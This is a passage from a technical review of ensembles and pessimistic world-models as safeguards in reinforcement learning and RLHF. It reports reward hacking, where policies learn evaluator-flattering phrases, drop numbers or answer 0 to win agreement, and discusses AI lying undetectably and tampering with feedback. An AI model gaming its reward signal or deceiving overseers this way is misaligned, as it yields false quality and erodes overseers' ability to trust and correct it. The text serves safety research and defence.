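All the agents had encountered lava in training. The new environments had the same rewards and rules of motion and differed only in their starting layout. So the experiment tests the agents on new arrangements of a danger they already know, which is a milder problem than the one Cohen and Hutter's agent faces. Averaging could help in the grids because most of the nine networks had learned that lava is bad and only some misjudged a given layout.

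If no training environment had contained lava, all of the blocker's labels would have been "no catastrophe", and a classifier trained on them would have learned to block nothing. The nine networks would also have had no examples to push their values for lava towards −1.

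## What happens when a policy is optimised against the ensemble

Researchers usually test an ensemble on unfamiliar inputs chosen without regard to its mistakes. A policy trained against the ensemble, however, moves towards the inputs to which the members assign the highest values, including any that they all overestimate. Lu and colleagues' half-cheetah results hint at this problem, since disagreement tracked model error less closely once policies had trained inside the model.

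### How a search finds shared errors

Suppose a machine has one familiar button, green, worth 0.75, and 1,000 untried buttons, all worth 0. Each of five ensemble members wrongly values a tenth of the untried buttons at 1 and correctly values the rest at 0. The agent scores each button by the lowest of its five values and presses the button with the highest score. It therefore presses an untried button instead of green only if all five members wrongly value that button at 1.

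If the errors are independent, all five members misjudge a given button with probability 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that they all misjudge at least one of the 1,000 buttons is about 1%, so the ensemble nearly always protects the agent. Now suppose that each member still misjudges a tenth of the buttons, but a shared cause, perhaps a feature that every member has learned to associate with reward, makes all five misjudge the same 1% of the buttons. The agent finds about ten buttons that all five members value at 1, and it presses one of them.

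The table gives the chance that at least one of the buttons searched fools all five members.

| Buttons searched | Independent errors | Shared cause on 1% of buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

A sixth member would cut the independent rate tenfold but leave the shared rate at 1%. The members agree perfectly on the ten bad buttons, so a disagreement penalty is zero there and a halt threshold never triggers. If one of the 1,000 buttons really were worth 1, it would look the same as the ten bad ones, and the agent would pick it about one time in eleven.

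Ordinary tests would hardly distinguish the two ensembles, because the correlation between two members' errors is 0 in the first and only about 0.09 in the second.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same effect for networks that score a language model's responses. A search draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from J judges. If each judge's error has standard deviation σ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance

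v = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With five judges and ρ = 0.5, v is 0.6σ², the same as for 1.67 independent judges. At this ρ, no number of judges does better than two independent ones. The expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which falls as ρ rises, so more correlated judges agree more even though averaging them helps less.

If the errors have thin tails, like those of a normal distribution, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

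√(2 · v · ln K)

on average, apart from any offset that is the same for every response to the prompt. For five judges with ρ = 0.5, this limit is 2.9σ at K = 1,000 and 4.1σ at K = 1,000,000. With independent judges it would be 1.7σ at K = 1,000.

The formula assumes that the errors have thin tails. The shared error on the button machine has a standard deviation of about 0.1. For a normal error of that size the formula gives 0.37 at K = 1,000, but the agent overestimates its chosen button by 1. Afrin and Shihab warn that estimates of variance and correlation do not by themselves show that the tails are thin.

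They also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can detect a shared error. Suppose all five members value button 417 at 1 when it is worth 0. The members would give the same scores if the button really were worth 1, so the scores cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. Taking the minimum does not reduce the shared error, because each member's error is the shared part plus a part of its own, and the minimum only selects the most pessimistic of the individual parts.

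Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside measurement of quality. If that measurement is noisy, its noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two outside measurements whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

### The first tests on reward models

Most experiments on this effect use reward models, networks trained on human comparisons of responses to predict which one a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

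Developers usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. If the new policy always gives one particular response that had probability 1/1,000 under the old policy, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

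Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality cheaply. It labelled pairs of responses, and ensembles of five much smaller models learned from its labels. In one version the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs. The five models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

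The policy maximised the ensemble members' mean score, their minimum score, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. One optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 samples, true quality did not fall under either of the conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy.

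The other optimisation method was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The conservative rules reduced the decline in true quality but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

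In this design, the gold model that stands in for the true reward is itself a trained network. If it and the small models share a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly, the experiment counts exploiting that flaw as quality.

#### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences and varied the ensemble members' pretraining as well as their fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining seed determines the starting weights and which sample of the text corpus the model is trained on. A fine-tuning seed affects training only after the model has learned its representation of language.

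The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed more when one model was used to select the best of n responses. Models from other pretraining seeds scored the selected responses much lower than the selecting model did, while models from the same pretraining seed also scored them too high. Two models from different pretraining seeds picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

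An ensemble of five pretraining seeds makes more varied errors than an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, so averaging can cancel more of them. On the summary task, a larger evaluator preferred the pretraining-seed ensemble's choice to the original policy's response on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% for a typical single model. The aggregation rule mattered little, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

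Taking the minimum over an ensemble also needs a correction when its members are reward models trained on preference data. These data determine only the difference between two responses' scores, so a reward model could add 3 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing its training loss. The lowest score in the ensemble would then reflect arbitrary offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

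Even the pretraining ensembles did not stop reward hacking. The researchers found five habits that grew during training because every member rewarded them:

- On a dialogue task, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much more from the original, with the longest shared sequence doubling.
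- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

Omitting numbers is an easy way to avoid factual errors, and all the members of the ensemble gave high scores to responses that did so. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

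*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three linear heads reached a similar true reward to three separate models, and both did better than a single model under PPO. Because the heads share their features, this result suggests that much of an ensemble's gain here comes from averaging out small errors in the scores, which is easier than representing rival hypotheses.

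### Tests in 2026

Members from different developers might share fewer errors than members of one family. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?". The evaluator never saw the true answer. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when training with real answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

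Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but the policy collapsed in the same way, producing reasoning templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Averaging logarithms is already fairly pessimistic. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29, whereas the average of the probabilities is 0.68. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to satisfy all four.

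*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the policy was rewarded when its answer matched the majority of its own sampled answers. A model training on science questions learned to give 0 as the final answer to every question. In two examples, the model reached the correct result in its reasoning and then replaced it with 0. The samples came from one policy, so they could coordinate far more easily than separate networks could. Still, a training signal that rises with agreement gives the policy an incentive to produce agreement even when the answer is wrong.

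Ensembles also have theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which the average of reward models from different training runs converges. This average can approach only the mean over all such runs, so averaging removes errors that differ between runs but keeps the errors they share.

Changing the rule for combining the members' rewards does not remove this limitation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as approximations or limits of a single formula based on a probability distribution over rewards. If five members all give a bad response a reward of 0.9, their distribution has no spread and each of these rules returns 0.9.

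*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model, rather than an ensemble, to predict an interval and calibrates the interval's coverage on data. Coverage guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but a policy's responses resemble them less and less as it trains. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates across reward models but deliberately leaves out policy training, so its rankings do not show which estimates stay reliable when a policy is optimised against them.

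### More conservative training, more hacking

*Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that starting from a cautious policy can make the problem worse. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They trained one policy at each of three values of β, a coefficient that controls how closely the policy must stay to its reference.

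Each policy then trained further on grade-school mathematics problems. Its reward was the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, each trained on a different resample of a general preference dataset. Sahoo and colleagues compared the growth in this score with the growth in accuracy, the share of correct answers. Their measure of hacking damage adds up the gap between the two whenever the score has grown more.

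| β | Hacking damage | Average disagreement among the three members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

They attribute the trend to conservative training, which narrows the policy's range of responses. This makes the ensemble disagree more about those responses, and the policy exploits the disagreement.

The evidence is thin. With three values of β and no repeated runs, unrelated numbers would come out in this order one time in six. The paper fits a curve with three parameters to the three points to identify a safe value of β. As noted in its limitations section, this fit is little evidence of the curve's true shape.

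The damage measure is also distorted when a quantity starts at zero, because Sahoo and colleagues divide each quantity by its starting value plus a constant of about 10^−7. If the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would count as growth of three million. The gap in the least conservative run did fall to about minus three million. That run's low damage may therefore be partly an artefact, because any correct answer would push the gap far below zero, where it adds nothing to the damage.

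The explanation fits the data poorly too. The three policies had nearly identical entropies, between 0.81 and 0.82. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β, but the proposition it is meant to support is that entropy falls. The more conservative policies also produced responses closer to the reward models' training data, whereas according to the conclusion the hacking comes from responses further from it.

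The experiment also does not isolate the effect of conservative offline training, because the penalty during later training grew with β too. The policy maximised the ensemble's mean, so the result does not apply to rules that penalise disagreement. At most, the result suggests that staying near a reference gives no assurance when the reward comes from models trained on something else.

### Staying close to a model of a trusted policy

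*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to doubt that staying near a reference is enough. Its argument concerns an agent that maximises an imperfect reward under a limit on its KL divergence from a base policy. The base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what a trusted person would do by averaging over many hypotheses about that person.

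Training makes the imitator assign reasonable probability to everything the person does, but it doesn't make the imitator rule out everything the person would never do. Suppose the person never presses red and the imitator gives red a probability of 0.5%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses red.

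#### The argument

The proof uses the same construction as μ_E. For every hypothesis ν about the person, the class also contains a hypothesis ν′ that agrees with ν until some event E first happens and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Until E happens, the weight of ν′ therefore stays at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to write ν′ as a program:

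Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v·ξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program for its argument, and U is the function the agent maximises. The third term covers the product of v, the value the policy must exceed, and ξ, the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The small constant d covers the search for a good policy.

Once E happens, the imitator assigns the near-optimal policy a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), so the agent can switch to that policy with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits. If Δ were 20, that total would be at most about 20 bits (13.9 nats), even if the agent followed the new policy for a million steps.

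A hypothesis that the data cannot refute protects Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but it is a problem for the designer here, because the agent being optimised may exploit any behaviour to which the imitator gives some probability.

More data from the trusted person hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A simple new event is therefore always likely to turn up, and the safe divergence limit rises extremely slowly. Limiting total variation distance instead can be worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the base policy is the trusted person.

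#### The experiment

The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a real language model. They used Mixtral, without further training, both to play a student in a written conversation and as the base policy. The agent played the teacher, and its reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

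With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent used almost no more of the budget. The agent used most of the budget in the first few turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its budget moving towards the same behaviour, with moderate success.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but diverged by more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned. Silent replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 picked the untrained model over the 20-nat agent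 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that an optimiser can use a small budget to switch a predictor to a simple, unlikely behaviour, which here was harmless silence. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviours are usually simple, which must be true for the theorem to imply that the switch is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of four 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

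#### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator of the trusted person as the base policy. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the person by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it.

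| Hypothesis about the person | Weight | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

An agent limited by the Bayesian average needs a budget of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to press red. If it is limited by the minimum probability across the models instead, no finite budget is enough. The minimum probabilities add up to only 0.9, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

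If α is small enough, the true description of the person stays in the kept set with high probability. The minimum probability across that set is then never above the person's real probability, so any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is within the same budget of the person. The sum over time of the cube of the chance of asking for help is finite, so requests become increasingly rare. But if the kept hypotheses disagree about everything, the agent can do nothing without help.

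Sampling suits this kind of pessimism better than the kind that needs a model of ruin. The useful hypotheses here are those that rule out red, which have 90% of the weight in the table. Five exact posterior draws would all miss them once in 100,000 times, but would all miss μ_E in the earlier example 99.8% of the time.

Trained networks lose much of this advantage because language models give every token some positive probability. If the lowest of five networks gives silence a tenth of the average probability, choosing silence takes only 2.3 nats more than it would against the average. Networks trained on the same text may also all give simple repetition a fairly high probability. Cohen and colleagues call an ensemble a possible "step in the right direction", but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant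 mode of the posterior. They do not yet know how to compute a good approximation to their imitator.

### Modest penalties, limited search and fresh data

Developers could reply that they don't need a guarantee against every optimiser. Coste and colleagues found that a conservative ensemble and a very small KL penalty together prevented over-optimisation, and that four or five members gave most of the benefit. This is good evidence that the combination improves ordinary assistants, but weaker evidence that it protects against errors all the members share, since Eisenstein and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty and still found habits that every member rewarded.

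Whether a penalty counts as "small" also depends on what the agent discovers. When Cohen and colleagues tried a constant penalty per token, their agent ignored it once it had found a strategy with enough reward, and a larger penalty stopped the agent from learning. They recommend counting divergence over the whole episode. Many of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs went far beyond the 10 or 20 nats that were enough to silence the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, though the two studies estimate divergence differently.

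Limiting the search works well against rare errors with thin tails, because the bound in Afrin and Shihab grows slowly with K. If the members share an error on one action in a million, a search over 1,000 actions finds it about once in 1,000 searches, so a system that runs a million searches would find it about 1,000 times. Reinforcement learning also adapts its search to earlier scores instead of making a fixed number of random draws. Afrin and Shihab extend their guarantee to adaptive search only if the judges remain calibrated at every step given what the search has already seen, and a policy that is learning to exploit the judges undermines that condition.

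Fresh data have the best record of the three. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable over long training. With 1%, it fell slightly. Correcting an error that all the ensemble's members share requires outside information, which the true answers provide. A small number can be enough because the policy exploits the same errors repeatedly. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles still help when developers keep retraining the reward models on new human judgements.

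This works for mistakes that someone can check and that the system can survive. If a policy uses the same trick on 1,000 problems, checking 1% of them catches it about ten times. But if the policy needs to act only once, as with the red button in world C, checking 1% of its actions misses it 99% of the time.

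## Searching for the worst plausible model instead of sampling

Every method so far that uses several models collects them first and then looks for the worst one. If none of them predicts ruin after red, no rule for combining them can produce that prediction. A designer can instead train one world-model to be as unfavourable as the evidence allows. Training lowers the return the model predicts for the agent's current policy while keeping the model almost as accurate on the recorded data as the best available one.

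### Defining the set by a limit on misfit

Suppose a world-model has weights φ. Its loss on one recorded step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and L(φ) is the average over all steps. If φ̂ are the best-fitting weights and ζ is the extra loss that the designer tolerates, the agent solves

max_π min_φ V_φ^π subject to L(φ) ≤ L(φ̂) + ζ

In the toy case, worlds A and C gave the single green payment probability 0.6, a loss of 0.51, while B gave it 0.2, a loss of 1.61. With ζ = 0.5, the set contains A and C. Red's worst value across these two worlds is 0, so the agent presses green. C belongs to the set for any ζ, even zero, because A and C fit equally well. The credible set at β = 0.8 left C out because C's posterior weight was only 0.15.

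This set ignores the prior, but a designer can include it by adding a model's description length to its total loss. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If μ_E takes ten more bits to describe than μ, its total is 6.9 nats higher, so a limit of 7 nats keeps it in the set whenever μ has the lowest total. Going from ten to twenty extra bits raises the limit needed to 13.9 nats, whereas it multiplies the number of posterior draws needed by about 1,000.

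### Pessimism over every model that fits

The theory comes from *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021). The agent has a fixed dataset and a class M of candidate models that includes the true one. The paper assumes the agent knows the reward function, so ruin has to be represented as a transition to states with zero reward. One version of the algorithm limits the loss as above. Another keeps each model whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the data, is at most ξ.

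The central argument is short. If the true model is in the set, the worst-case value of any policy is at most its true value. The agent picks the policy π̂ with the highest worst-case value, so π̂ really earns at least as much as the worst-case value of any rival policy π\*. The agent can therefore fall short of π\* only by the amount that the worst model undervalues π\*. Uehara and Sun bound this amount, with probability 1 − δ, by

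c · (1 − γ)^(−2) · √( κ · ln(c′|M|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of recorded steps, |M| is the number of candidate models, and c and c′ are constants. The coverage coefficient κ compares a model's squared error on the situations that π\* visits with its squared error on the recorded data, and takes the largest ratio over all models in the class.

Suppose A is the true world and the data contain only green presses. If π\* always presses green, κ is 1, and four times as much data halves the bound. If π\* presses red, world C has no error on the data but a large error on red, so κ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The agent is therefore guaranteed to compete only with policies that the data cover.

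In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) say that two lemmas behind the likelihood version are incorrect. They prove a similar bound for a set of models whose KL divergence from the best-fitting model is limited.

### RAMBO: alternating between model and policy

Uehara and Sun's algorithms do not explain how to find the worst model in a large class. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn the constraint into a second term in the loss and alternate between two learners:

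1. Train the world-model on the dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Run the current policy inside the model for two or five steps, starting from recorded states.
3. Improve the policy and its value network on an equal mixture of recorded and imagined steps.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce λ·V_φ^π + L(φ), then return to step 2.

The gradient of the value with respect to the model's weights is

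∇_φ V = E[ (r + γ·V(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇_φ log T_φ(s′, r | s, a) ]

where T_φ is the probability that the model gives to the next state and reward. The bracket is positive when an imagined outcome beats the value network's forecast. Step 4 makes such outcomes less probable and disappointing ones more probable. On recorded situations the fit term L(φ) resists the change, but the loss contains nothing that resists it elsewhere.

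In a one-dimensional test, the data covered only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and an ordinary model extrapolated that an action near 1 was best. After 15 rounds with λ = 0.03, the adversarial model still fitted the data but predicted poor outcomes for the other actions. The policy settled near 0.3, the best action in the data.

RAMBO trains an ensemble of five networks, but it trains them all adversarially, picks one at random to simulate each rollout and never measures their disagreement. The table gives average scores on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, as reported by Rigter and colleagues. COMBO, a competing method, lowers value estimates for simulated steps outside the data.

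| Dataset type | RAMBO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 38.8 | 21.2 |
| Medium | 85.8 | 71.8 | 74.9 |
| Medium-replay | 83.5 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| Medium-expert | 81.8 | 85.9 | 99.1 |
| All twelve | 68.9 | 64.4 | 64.1 |

Without adversarial updates, RAMBO's average score fell from 68.9 to 57.9. The benefit varied by dataset. On hopper medium, with five-step rollouts, the adversary raised the score from 47.5 to 92.8, but on half-cheetah medium-expert it made almost no difference (92.9 against 93.7). On four of the twelve datasets, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no adversary.

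Rigter and colleagues chose among three settings by running the policies in the true environment. They also tried choosing without the true environment, by taking the setting with the lowest and most stable value estimates, and the average score dropped only to 65.5. This is encouraging for an agent that has to be safe the first time it acts. But on a set of maze tasks, RAMBO averaged 11, while the best method, which uses no world-model, averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may be too aggressive in the mazes and collide with walls.

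#### Later comparisons

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, point out that RAMBO's published λ is very small, at 0.0003. On half-cheetah medium-expert, value estimates were much the same at λ = 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1 they diverged to very negative values, and at 0.1 the gradient exploded and training collapsed. At least on that dataset, there is therefore only a narrow range of λ between an adversary that has little effect and one that destroys the value estimates.

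Qiao and colleagues replace the gradient with a search among nearby states. For each recorded step, they sample states within a distance ξ of the real next state, find the lowest value, and train the model to predict a next state with about that value. The designer controls caution through ξ. Qiao and colleagues report more stable training and higher scores than RAMBO's. But if red has never been pressed, ruin from pressing it is not near any recorded outcome. They acknowledge that caution away from the data therefore depends on how the network generalises.

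Chen and colleagues emphasise another weakness of alternating updates. Each learner treats the other as fixed, although the worst model depends on the policy, and Chen and colleagues know of no convergence guarantee for this procedure. Their own method treats the policy as a leader that anticipates how the model will respond. It also adjusts the weight on the fit term during training, raising it when the model exceeds its limit. They report better scores than RAMBO's on the standard tasks and the best scores among the compared methods when they added noise to the environment.

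*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports unstable learning curves for RAMBO and higher scores for its own method on twelve tasks. All three papers promote a rival method, but their reports of instability are consistent with Rigter and colleagues' own remark that too large a λ makes training unstable.

### Why a search reaches models that random seeds miss

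Take the small network from earlier, f = a + b·x + c·z, where x is 1 for red and z is 1 once somebody has pressed red. Suppose the policy presses red once and green from then on. With γ = 0.99, the model gives this policy the value

0.01·(a + b) + 0.99·(a + c)

The recorded green presses determine a but neither b nor c. A step that lowers the value therefore reduces c 99 times as fast as b, so the search mainly lowers the predicted reward after the red press, which is how μ_E differs from the truth. Only about one randomly initialized network in 740 began with c low enough to predict no reward at all after red. The adversary moves c in that direction from any starting point, even if no one has specified in advance that red is the event to worry about.

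The search may stop well short of ruin. With b = 0.25, always pressing green has the higher value once c falls below about −0.0025. The policy then abandons red, so its value no longer depends on c and training stops lowering c. The finished model makes red only slightly unattractive, which is enough for this choice. If red seemed to offer a much larger gain, the policy would keep choosing it for longer and training would push c further down.

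A designer who used the finished model for another purpose, such as estimating how dangerous red is, would therefore get an answer that understates the danger.

### An adversary against lying and tampering

In the online post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes a similar adversary for advanced agents. The adversary's world-model assigns the agent low rewards, but its loss in predicting the recorded observations and rewards must not be much higher than the best model's. This loss may include a penalty on complexity. The agent trains entirely inside the adversary's model, while an outer loop lets it act in the world and collect more data.

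His main example is lying. Suppose developers collect data in which every lie received the lowest possible reward. One world-model that fits these data assigns that reward to all lies, and another assigns it only to lies that a human can recognise. The second may well be more probable, since it describes how the punishments came about, but under it an undetectable lie goes unpunished. A search for low rewards favours the first model.

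Feedback tampering has the same structure. If every recorded attempt was punished, the data fit both a model in which all tampering is punished and one in which only unsuccessful tampering is punished. The adversary can choose the model in which all tampering is punished even if the other is more probable.

Cohen argues that this makes novel actions part of the policy's training data. In ordinary training, a new kind of lie is out of distribution for the policy because no training step covered it. Inside the adversary's model, the policy can try lies that no human has encountered and be punished for them.

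This holds for the policy, but the extrapolation now happens in the world-model, whose forecasts for new lies still go beyond the evidence. The search is designed to bias those forecasts downwards. This approach can still fail if the policy never tries the lie during training, or if the real observations it later receives look unlike anything the adversary's model generated.

The argument also depends on clean data. Suppose the record contains 1,000 lies, three of which went unpunished because nobody noticed them. A model that predicts punishment regardless of detection must attribute the three escapes to chance, and its total loss on the 1,000 outcomes is about 20 nats. A model based on detection could explain all of them with almost no loss. If the limit is 10 nats, the first model, which Cohen wants in the set, is excluded unless the detection model's extra complexity offsets enough of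 the gap.

Cohen applies the same reasoning to the eliciting latent knowledge puzzle, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. An AI system guards a diamond, and developers train a "reporter" network on human labels to say whether the diamond is still there. A reporter that translates the system's knowledge fits the labels, but so does one that predicts what a human would conclude from the video, which a clever thief could fool. Cohen suggests either training several reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft, or training one reporter with a small extra loss for reporting that the diamond is safe. The first option is sampling, and it works only if at least one reporter is a translator. The second is a search, which pushes the reporter to report a theft wherever the labels don't settle the question.

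### Members that fit the data and disagree elsewhere

Some methods keep an ensemble but add a training signal that makes its members differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several output heads to fit the labelled data, and adds a term that reduces the statistical dependence between their predictions on unlabelled inputs from a new setting. It then uses a few extra labels to choose a head. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) trains models one after another, and each new model has to fit the labelled data and predict differently from the earlier ones on unlabelled inputs.

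For a two-way outcome, Pagliardini and colleagues' disagreement loss on an unlabelled input is

−log[ p₁·(1 − p₂) + p₂·(1 − p₁) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the earlier and the new model. Suppose the question is whether red pays, and the first model gives p₁ = 0.9. The loss is lowest at p₂ = 0, so the new model predicts that red never pays, and a pessimist who takes the minimum avoids red. No random seed had to produce that prediction by luck.

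If the first model gives p₁ = 0.4, however, the loss is lowest at p₂ = 1. The minimum of the two probabilities therefore stays at 0.4, whereas an adversary would push it towards 0. Training for disagreement can move the second model's prediction up or down, so it produces caution only when the earlier models are optimistic. The method also needs unlabelled inputs that include the dangerous case. An agent's designer can easily make such inputs by pairing recorded states with actions that nobody took, but cannot easily supply states that nobody has reached.

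Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, keep the ensemble members fixed and vary their weights. They start from equal prior weights on M members and allow each weight to rise or fall by a factor of at most δ, so it lies between 1/(δM) and δ/M. Each choice of prior weights gives a posterior over the members, and averaging the members under that posterior gives one prediction. These predictions form a set of probabilities called a credal set.

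The five ensemble members that fitted the green presses equally well valued red at 0.35, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. Their plain average is 0.75, the same as green's value. With δ = 2, each weight lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The most pessimistic choice puts 0.4 on the lowest member, 0.3 on the next and 0.1 on each of the others, which gives 0.60. With δ = 5, the result is 0.43. As δ grows, the result approaches the minimum of 0.35 but can never go below it. This approach therefore gives a designer finer control over caution without adding a new hypothesis.

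Shaker and Hüllermeier tested the idea on forests of ten decision trees that could decline to answer the most uncertain cases. Ranking cases by total uncertainty worked about as well with the set as with ordinary Bayesian averaging. One measure of the set's epistemic uncertainty seemed to work better than its Bayesian counterpart. They used δ = 2 throughout and left open how to tune it.

### Bounding the probability of harm

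Bengio and colleagues apply the search to a guardrail, a check that runs before each action and rejects it if the probability of harm is too high. The designer specifies the harm. The guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability of that harm under the true but unknown hypothesis, and averaging over the posterior cannot provide such a bound.

One of their bounds applies to independent data from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the forecast of the hypothesis with the largest product. That product is at least as large as the true hypothesis's. Once the data have made the true hypothesis the most probable, the chosen one has no more weight than the true one, so it must predict at least as high a probability of harm.

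In the toy case, only world C predicts harm from pressing red, so C has the largest product and the guardrail blocks the press. The search depends only on relative weights, so the designer can maximise the logarithm of prior times likelihood times probability of harm without knowing the posterior's scaling constant. This objective closely resembles RAMBO's loss, except that it uses the probability of harm where RAMBO uses low return.

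The condition that the true hypothesis becomes the most probable one fails for actions without data. Suppose C is the true world, where red is certain to cause harm, and has weight 0.1, while another hypothesis with weight 0.5 gives red a 30% chance of harm. Multiplying weight by harm probability gives 0.1 for C and 0.15 for the other hypothesis, so the guardrail forecasts 30% when the real probability is 100%. More green presses might never correct this, because both hypotheses can predict the same results for green.

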